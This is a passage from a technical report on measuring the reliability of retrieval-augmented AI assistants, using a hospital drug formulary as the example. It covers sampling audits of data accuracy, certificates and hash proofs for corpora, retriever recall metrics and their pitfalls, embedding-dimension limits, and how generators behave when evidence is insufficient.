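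Their preferred design first draws subjects, giving each a chance proportional to its number of facts, and then draws typically three to five facts about each one. On MOVIE, this cut the checking time from 3.53 hours to 1.4 hours. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies the same family of designs beyond knowledge graphs, to links between names in a text and entries in a database.

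A formulary audit could draw drugs in the same way and check five facts about each. But errors about one drug often occur together, for instance because the whole entry is out of date, so five facts about one drug are less informative than five facts about different drugs. Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of facts per drug and *ρ* is the correlation between errors about the same drug. With *m* = 5 and *ρ* = 0.25, 600 facts give only as much information as 300 independent ones, so a sample with no errors supports an upper limit of 1% on the error rate instead of 0.5%. An auditor who finds no errors cannot estimate *ρ* from the sample and has to assume a value.

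### Why a clean sample can mislead

The usual textbook method for calculating a margin of error, the Wald interval, fails when nearly all the records are correct. If a share *a* of *n* sampled facts is correct, the interval is

$$a\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If every sampled fact is correct, then *a* = 1, the square root is zero, and the method reports an accuracy of 100% with no uncertainty. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give an example, picked from real runs, in which all 30 sampled facts were correct and the Wald interval ran from 100% to 100%, although the graph was only 90% accurate.

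They then repeated the audit of each graph 1,000 times, each time checking at least 30 facts and stopping once the margin of error was 5 points or less. A 95% interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95% of runs, but the Wald interval did so in 82% on NELL and only 20% on YAGO. YAGO's figure is so low because 99% of its facts are correct, so about three-quarters of samples of 30 contain no error, and in each of those cases the auditor stops and reports 100% accuracy.

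Marchesin and Silvello recommend the Wilson interval, which never has zero width. For a sample with no errors, it runs from *n*/(*n* + 3.84) to 1, so 30 correct facts out of 30 support an accuracy of at least 88.7%. The interval contained the true accuracy in more than 95% of runs on both graphs. Reaching the 5-point margin took an average of 116 facts on NELL, which has 1,860 facts, and 131 on an artificial graph with more than 100 million, so the size of the graph made little difference. They also found that the Wilson interval needs the correction for effective sample size. On an artificial set of labels in which errors clustered, leaving out the correction produced up to 2.5 times as many unreliable intervals.

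A hospital might prefer a statement that the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.5%, but a confidence interval doesn't support that statement. *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation* (Marchesin and Silvello, 2025) proposes Bayesian intervals that do. The auditor starts with a probability distribution over possible error rates and updates it with the sample. If every rate is equally likely at the start, a sample of 600 records with no errors gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.5%, the same limit the rule of three gives. An auditor who starts with more confidence in the data will get a lower limit from the same sample, so the certificate has to state the starting assumption.

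### Language models as checkers

If an auditor had a language model check all 10,000 entries, the resulting accuracy estimate could be too high. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations* (Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, 2024) tested language models as checkers on DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. The models did about as well as low-quality human checkers, but they tended to overestimate the graph's accuracy, which is dangerous because it could lead an auditor to certify inaccurate data. *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) found that estimates taken directly from language models could differ from the true accuracy by up to 45%. The models in that study answered from memory, so a model given the approved label would probably do better.

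A safer use for the models' judgments is to guide sampling. Several models vote on each fact, and the software groups subjects by their average vote. People then check a random sample from each group, and the auditor weights the results by group size. If the models are good at spotting suspicious subjects, each group is fairly uniform and a small sample is enough. Poor judgments make the audit cost more but don't bias the estimate, because people decide which facts are correct. This method reduced costs by 11% to 54% on real graphs.

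### Errors in the entries people ask about

The bound on false answers must be calculated from the share of questions that depend on a wrong entry, which can be far higher than the share of wrong entries. If 50 of the formulary's 10,000 entries are wrong but 4% of questions depend on them, P(source wrong) is 4% instead of 0.5%, and the bound rises from 4.5% to 8%.

If *u<sub>i</sub>* is the share of questions that depend on entry *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the entry is wrong and 0 when it is right, the rate that matters is

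$$P(\text{source wrong})=\sum_i u_i\,w_i$$

If each question depends on one entry, an auditor can estimate P(source wrong) by sampling questions instead of entries. She draws 600 questions at random from the assistant's log, and a pharmacist identifies and checks the entry needed to answer each one correctly. If none of the 600 questions leads to a wrong entry, the rule of three puts P(source wrong) below 0.5%. This may also take less work than sampling entries, since many questions will lead to the same few entries, and the pharmacist only has to check each one once.

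The two kinds of sample can give very different results. Suppose only 10 entries are wrong, but 4% of questions draw on them. A random sample of 600 entries has a 54% chance of missing all ten. A random sample of 600 questions would include about 24 that draw on wrong entries, and has almost no chance of missing all ten.

Irrera, Marchesin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trust*, describe a way to combine the two. They scored the popularity of each fact in DBpedia based on how often it came up in query logs, divided the facts into seven popularity bands, and sampled each band separately. Accuracy did not rise or fall with popularity. If the same were true of the formulary, the share of wrong entries would be a reasonable estimate of the share of questions affected. But a hospital can't assume this, because a single change in prescribing advice can make the entries for several widely used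 drugs wrong at once. In NELL and YAGO, Gao and colleagues did find that accuracy tended to be higher for subjects with more facts.

Sampling by use requires a log of past questions. A new assistant has none, so the auditor would need a substitute, such as questions that wards have asked the hospital pharmacy. Sampling by use also leaves rare questions almost unchecked. A question that makes up one in 10,000 of those asked has about a 6% chance of appearing in a sample of 600. But an error in the dose of a rarely used chemotherapy drug could kill someone, so such entries need a separate check.

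Either kind of audit estimates an accuracy rate but does not identify the wrong entries outside the sample. Irrera and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to use their results to rank facts. Most facts about a subject fell into the same band and so had the same estimated accuracy, which made it impossible to tell false facts from true ones. They therefore built a second system, ALADDIN, which scores each fact separately, flags suspicious ones, and learns from people's corrections.

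### Looking for contradictions

Software can also compare the documents in a corpus with each other, which requires no outside authority. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use a language model to break each document into facts of the form entity, attribute and value. The software groups the facts by entity and attribute, flags any group where two documents give different values, and records which documents conflict. The score for this part of the audit is the share of groups without a conflict. If one page of the formulary gave 700 mg for the nurse's patient and another gave 1,400 mg, the software could point the pharmacist to both.

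González and Díaz write that their framework "does not certify factual truth". It would find no conflict between two documents that repeat the same error. Its matching is also literal, so it would miss a conflict between a page on paracetamol and a page on acetaminophen, which are the same drug. It could report a false conflict if, for example, the language model extracted gabapentin's maximum doses of 3,600 mg and 700 mg without the level of kidney function each applies to.

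They tested the framework on their own company's platform, using 100 combinations of questions and small corpora built for the purpose. In several cases, the retrieved passages contradicted each other even though the answer was right. Testing only the final answers would have missed these conflicts, and the same system could pick the other passage next time.

### What a data-quality certificate covers

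The international data quality standard ISO/IEC 25012 defines accuracy as the degree to which data correctly represent the true value of something in a specific context of use. It distinguishes syntactic accuracy from semantic accuracy. A dose of "70O mg", with a letter in place of the last zero, is a syntactic error, which a program can catch. A dose of 1,400 mg where the right one is 700 mg is a semantic error, and it looks like any other valid dose. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25024, provides measures of data quality, such as the share of values that are accurate.

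Two other families of standards focus more on how an organization handles its data. ISO 8000 covers data quality management and the exchange of records, such as product descriptions, between organizations. ISO/IEC 5259 covers data for analytics and machine learning, and has parts on measures, management and governance.

ISO writes standards, but independent certification bodies issue the certificates. A certificate for a management process attests that the organization has procedures for finding and correcting errors and follows them. An organization can meet that requirement and still publish a formulary with the wrong dose of gabapentin. An evaluation based on ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024 can attest to measured accuracy, but the evaluator has to compare the values with something she takes to be true, and the standards don't specify the right dose of gabapentin.

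A hospital that wants to use a certificate in the bound therefore needs the details of the audit, including how many records the auditor checked, how she drew them, which authority she compared them with, and what errors she found. It also needs to know whether a "record" is a whole entry or a single fact. If each entry contains 20 facts and 0.5% of facts are wrong, as many as 10% of entries could contain an error.

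### How long a certificate holds

A certificate describes the corpus on the day of the audit, and a formulary changes all the time. For new material, Gao and colleagues suggest treating each batch of additions as a separate group. The auditor keeps the old result, samples only the new batch, and weights the two by size. If 0.5% of the original 10,000 entries are wrong and the hospital adds 1,000 entries of which 3% are wrong, the new rate is

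$$\frac{10{,}000\times 0.005+1{,}000\times 0.03}{11{,}000}\approx 0.73\%$$

In their experiments, this cost up to 80% less than starting again. The disadvantage is that an unlucky first sample distorts every later estimate.

This approach also misses facts that become outdated after the first audit. For example, the metformin entry matched the approved label until 2016, when the FDA changed the label but the entry stayed the same. To catch such cases, the auditor has to sample old entries again or follow the authority's announcements of changes. If an assistant searches the open web, the auditor has no fixed list of records to sample from.

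Adding documents can also change answers to questions that the system already handled. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. They used FineWeb, a large collection of web pages that the search service had split into seven parts. The system searched one part, then three, then all seven, with the same language model, prompt and number of retrieved documents. They asked it 400 questions from Natural Questions, twice at each corpus size.

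The repeats were necessary because a language model can give different answers even when nothing has changed. Ning and Li compare the disagreement between answers from the small and the large corpus with the disagreement between two answers from the same corpus:

$$\text{excess churn}=21.125\%-10.875\%=10.25\text{ percentage points}$$

A language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing, without knowing which corpus either came from. On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave the same answer both times with each corpus, but the answer changed with the corpus. For example, it identified Darth Vader's ship as the Devastator with the small corpus and as the Executor, a different ship, with the large one. Some changes were improvements. The system could name the actress who played Jill Bigelow in the series *Line of Duty* with the large corpus but not with the small one.

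The overall score barely showed any of this. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by only 1.5 points, because across 800 before-and-after pairs, 34 new matches offset most of the 46 lost ones. In another 155 pairs, the answer changed but didn't match the reference before or after, so the score stayed the same.

The effect was smaller on 200 questions from another test set, TriviaQA, where the excess was 2.1 points. On 100 of the original questions, a second model from the same developer had an excess of 8.75 points while its score went up.

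It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to a formulary. The update was drastic, since the data grew from one part of a web collection to seven. On average, only 1.19 of the eight documents retrieved for a question were the same before and after. The system was also not strong, since the model scored slightly better without retrieval. No person checked the automated judge, though a model from another company agreed with it on 96% of a sample of pairs.

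Even so, the experiment shows a risk that a data audit cannot detect. If the hospital adds 1,000 correct entries, some of them may push the right passage out of the context for an old question, so some answers can get worse even as the error rate of the corpus falls. A hospital that updates its formulary would therefore need to run a fixed set of questions on the old and new versions, at least twice each, and have a pharmacist review the answers that changed.

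### Proving which data the system used

A certificate is also useless if the vendor runs the assistant on a different corpus from the one the auditor checked. Cryptography can rule this out. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and changing a single dose in the file gives a completely different string. The auditor computes the hash of the formulary, adds the date and her findings, and signs the result with her private key. Anyone with her public key and a copy of the formulary can confirm that it is the version she audited.

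A variant called a hash tree makes it possible to check a single passage. The software hashes each passage, then hashes the results in pairs until one string remains, and the auditor signs that string. To show that the gabapentin table belongs to the audited formulary, the vendor only has to supply the table and about 16 hashes, even if there are 65,000 passages. The vendor can do this without publishing the corpus. Ning and Li similarly published plain hashes of questions and retrieved passages while withholding the text.

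The hospital may still want evidence that the vendor's server is using that corpus. In remote attestation, a processor with a built-in secret key computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash. The hospital compares this hash with that of the version the auditor approved. The hospital has to trust the processor's manufacturer, and the approved software has to check the hash of the corpus at startup.

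In principle, a vendor could also provide a cryptographic proof that the passages in the context were the top results of a stated search over the signed corpus. The hospital could verify the proof without repeating the search or seeing the other passages. Producing such a proof takes much more computation than the search itself. It would also show only that the search followed its rules, so it would still be valid if those rules ranked the Horizant table above the gabapentin table and gave the nurse the wrong passage.

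All of these methods establish which data the system used, but they don't guarantee that it is true. If someone planted a false dose before the audit and the auditor's sample missed it, her signature also covers the false dose. Unlike a signature, some system designs can limit the damage from a few corrupted passages.

### Who decides what is true

One objection to certified data is that it gives the certifier too much power, because whoever picks the reference authority decides which records count as errors. A vendor who pays the auditor could steer her towards a lenient authority, and a government could require a certifier to mark inconvenient facts as false. Even an honest certifier can make an accepted error harder to correct. Before 2016, an auditor who compared the metformin entry with the approved label would have passed it and marked an entry with today's advice as wrong.

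Part of the answer is for the auditor to certify a narrower claim. She can attest that at most 0.5% of the formulary's entries differed from the approved labels on a certain date, and let the hospital decide whether to trust the labels. She must publish the sample and her verdict on each record, so that anyone who doubts her result can draw another sample and compare it with another authority.

An auditor can also make it harder to cheat with the sample. Ning and Li announced beforehand that they would choose test questions in order of their hashes, so nobody could pick the convenient ones. The auditor could choose records the same way, as long as the vendor has committed to the corpus before learning which records she will check.

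A certificate can have an expiry date, and the hospital can let nurses and pharmacists challenge an entry before then, so that errors don't become permanent. Where good authorities disagree, the corpus can keep both values with their sources, the way González and Díaz's software records conflicts, so that the certifier doesn't have to choose one.

These measures work well for drug doses, because hospitals already rely on approved labels and can name the one they used. They help less with questions that have no accepted authority, such as the causes of a war or the effects of a tax. Two auditors could follow the same procedure with different references and certify corpora that contradict each other. And if every available authority contains the same mistake, as the labels for metformin arguably did, an audit against any of them will miss it.

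## Tests of the retriever: what recall shows and what it leaves out

A correct formulary doesn't help the nurse if the gabapentin kidney table never reaches the generator. The worked example set P(missing), the term for this risk in the bound on false answers, at 5%. A developer usually has the retriever's recall instead, which can differ greatly from one minus P(missing).

### Recall at k

For a question *q*, let *G*(*q*) be the set of passages needed to answer it, and let *S<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) be the *k* passages that the retriever ranks highest. Recall at *k* is

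$$\text{recall@}k(q)=\frac{|S_k(q)\cap G(q)|}{|G(q)|}$$

and a tester averages it over many questions.

Suppose a tester tries three questions on the medicines assistant. The nurse's question needs two passages, the kidney table and the note on which products it covers, which the retriever ranks second and eighth. A question about tramadol needs one passage, ranked first, and a question about metformin needs one, ranked 30th. Recall at 5 is ½, 1 and 0 for the three questions, or 50% on average. Average recall is 67% at 10 and 100% at 50.

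Recall never falls as *k* grows, and a retriever that returned the whole corpus would score 100%, so a recall figure means little without its *k*. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested one embedding model on 830 hard research questions. The model found 14.5% of the needed documents in its top 5 results, 47.7% in its top 100 and 76.7% in its top 1,000. If the context has room for five passages and no reranker reorders the list, recall at 5 is the relevant figure.

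### Agreement with an exact search

Developers of vector databases use "recall" for something else. For them, it measures how closely an approximate nearest-neighbour search agrees with an exact search of all the vectors. If *N<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) is the set of *k* passages that the exact search returns and *Ñ<sub>k</sub>*(*q*) the set that the approximate search returns, recall in this sense is

$$\frac{|\tilde N_k(q)\cap N_k(q)|}{k}$$

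Calculating this recall does not require knowing which passages answer the question. If the kidney table ranks 40th in an exact search, an approximate search that returns the exact search's top ten has 100% recall but still misses the table. A database vendor's claim of 95% recall therefore gives the hospital no information about P(missing).

To test whether lowering this kind of recall makes answers worse, Dimitropoulos (2026), in *ANN Search*, took the ten exact nearest passages for each question and replaced up to six of them with the passages ranked just below the top ten, which reduced recall from 100% to as little as 40%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the answers, and a language model graded them. On three data sets with reference answers written by people, the average grade varied by less than 1% across that range. On two others, where the reference was Llama's own answer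 from the exact results, the grade fell by 1.5% or less.

The replacements were almost as close to the question as the passages they replaced, which probably explains most of this. A question that needs only one or two of the ten passages may also still have them after several swaps. The corpora were small (3,358 to 78,675 texts). Two of the quality measures scored general similarity of wording, so they would hardly change if an answer gave 300 mg instead of 700 mg. The experiment is good evidence that approximation in the database does little harm on average, but it doesn't show that a system can do without the passages a question needs.

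### Which passages count as needed

To calculate evidence recall, a tester has to know *G*(*q*) for every test question. A pharmacist can't read 65,000 passages for each question, but she can judge a shortlist of likely ones. If she marks the kidney table as needed but overlooks the note on products, *G*(*q*) contains one passage instead of two, and a retriever that finds only the table scores 100% recall instead of 50%.

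For large collections, researchers often use pooling. They run several retrievers, combine the top results of each into a pool, and have people judge only the passages in the pool. Everything outside it counts as irrelevant, so the recall calculation leaves out any relevant passage that every retriever missed. If ten passages are relevant and the pool contains eight of them, a retriever that found all eight has a measured recall of 100%, although its true recall is 80%. Pooling can also be unfair to a new retriever, which gets no credit for finding a useful passage that nobody has judged.

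Another method is to pick a passage and write a question that it answers. The needed passage is then known from the start, but the writer tends to borrow its words. Someone looking at the kidney table will probably write "renal impairment", where a nurse might type "kidney failure". The shared wording makes the search easier than it would be on the ward. Every question written this way also has an answer in the corpus, while some questions that nurses ask do not.

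Chen and colleagues started with 1,266 questions that had known answers and asked o3, an OpenAI model, to find web pages supporting each answer. They dropped 124 questions because o3 supplied no usable evidence and 137 because they could not download every page it cited. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence for the rest and searching for what was missing. Another 175 questions were dropped at this stage, mostly because the students could not find enough evidence. The remaining 830 questions are those for which o3 or the students could find evidence, so retrievers would presumably do worse on the questions that were dropped.

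Recall also depends on what else is in the corpus. When Chen and colleagues expanded theirs from 100,195 documents to 9.8 million by adding web pages, the embedding model's recall at 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Nobody had judged the new pages for relevance, so some of those that displaced the known evidence may have been useful. But the accuracy of a language model that used this retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so at least part of the loss was probably real. BM25's recall rose from 4.7% to 8.0%, which Chen and colleagues attribute to better estimates of how rare each word is.

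When many documents repeat the same facts, recall can greatly understate how much of the needed information the retriever found. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested research systems on 57 BrowseComp-Plus questions with a corpus of 553 million documents. An average of 117 documents per question were listed as relevant. The paper's own system, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4, retrieved only 20% of these but answered 68% of the questions correctly, because one copy of a fact is enough. To find P(missing), a tester should therefore check whether the context contains each needed fact, not how many copies the retriever missed.

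### Questions that need several passages

Suppose 100 questions each need two passages, and the retriever has 95% recall, so it misses 10 of the 200 needed passages. It finds both passages for 90 questions if the misses affect ten different questions, but for 95 if it misses both passages for five questions. If misses are independent, it finds both passages for about 90% of questions (0.95²).

More generally, if each question needs *m* passages and average recall is *R*, then the share of questions for which the retriever misses something satisfies

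$$1-R\;\le\;P(\text{some passage missed})\;\le\;m(1-R)$$

If each question needs five passages, 95% recall could mean that the retriever found complete evidence for anywhere from 75% to 95% of questions. The tester can avoid this uncertainty by counting those questions directly, as von Däniken and colleagues did for HotpotQA. This takes no extra judgements, since the tester already knows which passages each question needs.

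### Evidence lost on the way to the context

Testers usually measure recall before the system trims the retrieved list to fit the context. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied how often this trimming removes the answer. The study's measure, answer-in-context, is 1 if a correct answer appears word for word in the final context and 0 otherwise.

The main tests used HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, three sets of questions that require facts from several documents. The generator had 3 billion parameters, and the context could hold only 160 tokens of evidence, roughly 120 words. For each question, Bala compared several ways of choosing which snippets to keep.

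The correlation between recall at 5 and whether the answer reached the context was 0.41 on HotpotQA, 0.37 on MuSiQue and 0.24 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Even the highest of these means that differences in recall account for only about 17% of the variation in that outcome.

Bala then looked only at the HotpotQA cases in which the retriever had put every needed document in its top five. In 27% of them, the final context, after trimming, did not contain the correct answer. The generator's answer exactly matched the reference in 50% of the cases where the final context contained the correct answer, and in 11% of the cases where it did not.

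These percentages come from 7,739 cases, which count the same question several times across different trimming methods and repeated runs. A minority of the 27% were not real losses, because the context gave the answer in other words. The 160-token limit is also extreme, since not even one 800-token chunk would fit. A commercial system with room for 20 such chunks should lose far fewer answers. Still, the result shows that P(missing) can be large even when the retriever's list has perfect recall.

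Answer-in-context also has weaknesses as a test of evidence. For the nurse's question, it would be 1 even if "700 mg" appeared only in an entry for some other drug. It also gives no credit for passages that connect one fact to another but don't contain the answer. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, one trimming method kept more of the needed documents than its rival but did not keep the answer more often, and the generator's answers were no better. Bala suggests that the extra documents helped with the reasoning without containing the answer. A hospital would still want such documents in the context so that the nurse could check each step.

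Trimming documents also mattered in BrowseComp-Plus. To save money, Chen and colleagues gave the models only the first 512 tokens of each document, although a retrieved document still counted in full toward recall. For 13.5% of the questions, the answer did not appear in the first 512 tokens of any document. When they let GPT-4.1 open full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

### Changing the retriever over a fixed corpus

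On the open web, a tester can't easily tell whether a system did better because of its retriever or because the pages had changed. BrowseComp-Plus avoids this problem by using a fixed corpus, so researchers can change the retriever and keep the language model, questions and documents the same. The table compares BM25 with an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Recall covers everything the model retrieved across all its searches for a question, and another language model judged the answers.

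| Language model | Recall with BM25 | Accuracy with BM25 | Recall with embeddings | Accuracy with embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.7% | 55.9% | 79.0% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 50.8% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.4% | 14.6% | 36.9% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.1% | 3.5% | 7.8% | 10.4% |

Higher recall came with higher accuracy for every model. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so missing evidence accounted for most of its errors.

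The same retriever had a recall of 79.0% with GPT-5 and 7.8% with Qwen3-32B. GPT-5 searched about 22 times per question, while Qwen3-32B searched about once and sometimes not at all. Recall in an agentic system therefore measures the model and the retriever together. A vendor who replaces the language model has to measure recall again, even if the search index is unchanged.

Newer systems do much better on these questions. With GPT-5.4, Vuong and colleagues reached 94.5% recall and 94.9% accuracy on all 830 questions. When they compared their search software with two alternatives, using the same index and language models, recall and accuracy usually rose together. But in one comparison on the corpus of 553 million documents, the system with slightly higher recall (6.9% against 6.6%) answered fewer questions correctly (22.8% against 33.3%). That comparison used only 57 questions, so the difference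 is six answers and may be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with Dimitropoulos's finding that recall could fall to 40% with little effect on answers. But Dimitropoulos replaced passages with others ranked close to them, while replacing BM25 with an embedding model changes the whole ranking. The questions also differ. BrowseComp-Plus questions have about six evidence documents each, and one model that Vuong and colleagues tested answered fewer than 5% of them without searching. A question about the maximum dose of a drug needs fewer passages, but the right one may have no close substitute.

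### Which sets of passages a search can return

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of entries in each vector, called its dimension, limits which sets of passages an embedding search can return.

Suppose a corpus has *n* passages, and for every set of *k* passages there is a question that needs exactly that set. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, there are six such sets. Each query and passage is represented by a vector of length 1, and a passage's score is the inner product of its vector with the query's. For each set *S*, the system needs a query vector *u<sub>S</sub>* that scores every passage in *S* at least 2γ above every passage outside *S*. This margin leaves room for noise and rounding.

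Now take two different sets, *S* and *T*. There is a passage *i* that belongs only to *S* and a passage *j* that belongs only to *T*. The query for *S* must score *i* at least 2γ above *j*, and the query for *T* must score *j* at least 2γ above *i*. Adding the two conditions gives

$$(u_S-u_T)\cdot(v_i-v_j)\ge 4\gamma$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* and *v<sub>j</sub>* are the vectors of the two passages. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the inequality can hold only if *u<sub>S</sub>* and *u<sub>T</sub>* are at least 2γ apart.

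The rest of the argument is about packing balls into a space. Draw a ball of radius γ around every query vector. Because the vectors are at least 2γ apart, the balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the *d*-th power of its radius, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)<sup>*d*</sup> small ones. There is one small ball for each set of *k* passages, which gives

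$$\binom{n}{k}\le\left(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{d}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d\ge\frac{\ln\binom{n}{k}}{\ln(1+1/\gamma)}$$

For γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly typical, embeddings need at least 521 dimensions for a search to be able to return any set of 100 documents out of 10 million. Returning any set of 1,000 requires at least 4,257 dimensions, and the largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096.

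The theorem is no obstacle for the medicines assistant. With 65,000 passages and sets of 20, the formula gives a minimum of 75 dimensions, and embedding models typically have several hundred or more. Nurses will also never need most of the possible sets. The minimum also depends on the margin. If the scores had unlimited precision and needed no margin, about 2*k* dimensions would be enough for a corpus of any size.

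Having more dimensions than the theorem's minimum doesn't guarantee success. Weller and colleagues ran a best-case test in which they adjusted the vectors directly to fit the test questions, without using any text. They needed about 19 dimensions to return every pair from 100 documents, although the minimum is 4. By extrapolation, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions would stop being enough for all pairs at around 4 million documents.

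### A simple task that embedding models fail

To test real models, Weller and colleagues built a data set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each question. The answers all come from the same 46 documents, and the questions cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs of these documents. A smaller version contains only those 46 documents.

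| Search method | Recall at 2, full set | Recall at 100, full set | Recall at 2, 46 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (many vectors per text) | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| Promptriever (one vector) | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Gemini embeddings (one vector) | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 embeddings (one vector) | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |

GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. It keeps a vector for each token, finds the best match in the document for each query token, and adds up the scores. This lets it match "apples" in the question with "apples" in a long list, whereas a single-vector model has to summarize the whole list in one vector.

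BM25 does well because the questions use the same words as the documents. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the smaller version with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and the Qwen3 model's by 39%. BM25 then did worse than most of the single-vector models.

A model's score on a standard benchmark did not predict its score on LIMIT. Weller and colleagues compared six embedding models' scores on LIMIT with their scores on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tests. The Qwen3 model had the highest average on BEIR but the second-lowest recall on LIMIT. A retriever's published score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will handle a different kind of question.

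### When a good query vector exists but the model misses it

The limit on dimensions doesn't explain the low scores on LIMIT. In the best-case test, 12 dimensions were enough for all pairs of the 46 documents, and the real models had up to 4,096. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the query encoder, the part of the model that turns a question into a vector.

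The researchers kept the document vectors fixed and had a computer search for the best query vector for each question. Recall with these query vectors shows the highest recall the document vectors allow. On LIMIT it was 100%, even for a small model with 768 dimensions. The researchers then trained a larger Qwen3 embedding model on 700 of the 1,000 questions. Its recall was 100% on those questions but 6.8% on the other 300, although its training had included every document relevant to them. A multi-vector model trained on the same 700 questions reached 99.8% on the other 300.

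The pattern was similar on more realistic data. Across 20 data sets, the document vectors made recall of at least 95% possible in nearly every case, but the query encoders mostly achieved less than 50% on questions they had not been trained on. The test was strict because a search could return only as many documents as the question needed. Returning 100 documents raised recall, but not to the level the document vectors made possible. Many of the data sets had fewer than 100 training questions, and Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that better training might close some of the gap.

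They also proved that a good query encoder can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. In their construction, each document has a code of zeros and ones, and a hidden rule turns a query into the code of the document at the centre of the right results. Each digit of the code depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of keywords from a secret list, so adding one keyword can change the results completely. A small neural network could calculate the code, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data would need exponentially many averages to do better than chance. Under certain conditions, the usual ways of training neural networks count as learning from averages.

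Real searches don't work like this, since adding "elderly" to a question about gabapentin shouldn't lead to unrelated drugs. Wikum and colleagues call their construction contrived, and they show that a program could recover the hidden rule quickly by solving equations from individual examples. The proof shows only that a common way of learning fails on some retrieval tasks.

Given these experimental results, a vendor who measured recall on the questions used to train the retriever could report 100% for a system that finds 6.8% of the needed documents for new questions. The hospital should therefore choose the test questions itself and keep them from the vendor until the test.

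### From a recall test to a limit on P(missing)

Suppose the hospital draws 600 questions at random from the assistant's log, and a pharmacist identifies the facts needed to answer each one. A tester runs the questions and checks whether the final context, after all trimming, contains all of those facts. If it does for 570 questions, P(missing) is about 5%, with a 95% upper confidence limit of about 6.7%. In the worked example, where the assistant answers 20% of the questions that lack evidence, this part of the bound would be at most about 1.3%.

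This limit holds for questions like those in the log and for the corpus, retriever, context size and language model the tester used. A developer can also use a calibration set to choose *k* so that P(missing) stays below a target, provided later questions meet certain assumptions.

Even if all 600 questions had complete evidence, the upper limit on P(missing) would be 0.5%, and the bound on false answers would fall only from 4.5% to 3.6%. Of that 3.6%, 3 percentage points come from answers that depart from a correct entry, and no test of the retriever can detect those answers.

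## Controlled experiments on the generator: what it does with the passages it receives

Two terms in the bound on false answers depend on the generator: how often it answers when evidence is missing (set at 20% in the worked example) and how often it departs from a correct source (set at 3%). Researchers measure this kind of behaviour by choosing the passages themselves or keeping the search fixed. If they give the same model the same question with different passages, they can attribute any change in its answers beyond its usual variation to the passages.

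The experimenter also decides how often each situation occurs, so the results are not error rates for real questions. Suppose a generator misreads 2% of simple entries and 15% of tables. It will misread its source on 3.3% of questions if a tenth of them need a table, and on 8.5% if half of them do. An experiment can measure the 2% and the 15%, but the share of questions that need a table has to come from the hospital's own log.

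### When the evidence is missing

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a formulary entry with the wrong dose of gabapentin is still sufficient context for a question about that dose. The context must also resolve any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" isn't enough to tell which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

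People labelled 115 deliberately difficult question-context pairs, judging the context sufficient in 63 and insufficient in 52. The table shows how four models from 2024 responded.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: false | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% |
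| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% |

These models answered between 38% and 50% of the questions that lacked evidence, about twice the 20% in the worked example. They also gave false answers when the evidence was there, so better retrieval alone would not have made them reliable.

For larger data sets, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label the contexts as sufficient or insufficient, since its labels had matched the human ones on 93% of the 115 pairs. On these sets, the best models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some were yes/no questions, which a guess gets right half the time. In others, the context supplied one fact and the model had learned the other in training. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would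 lose all these correct answers.

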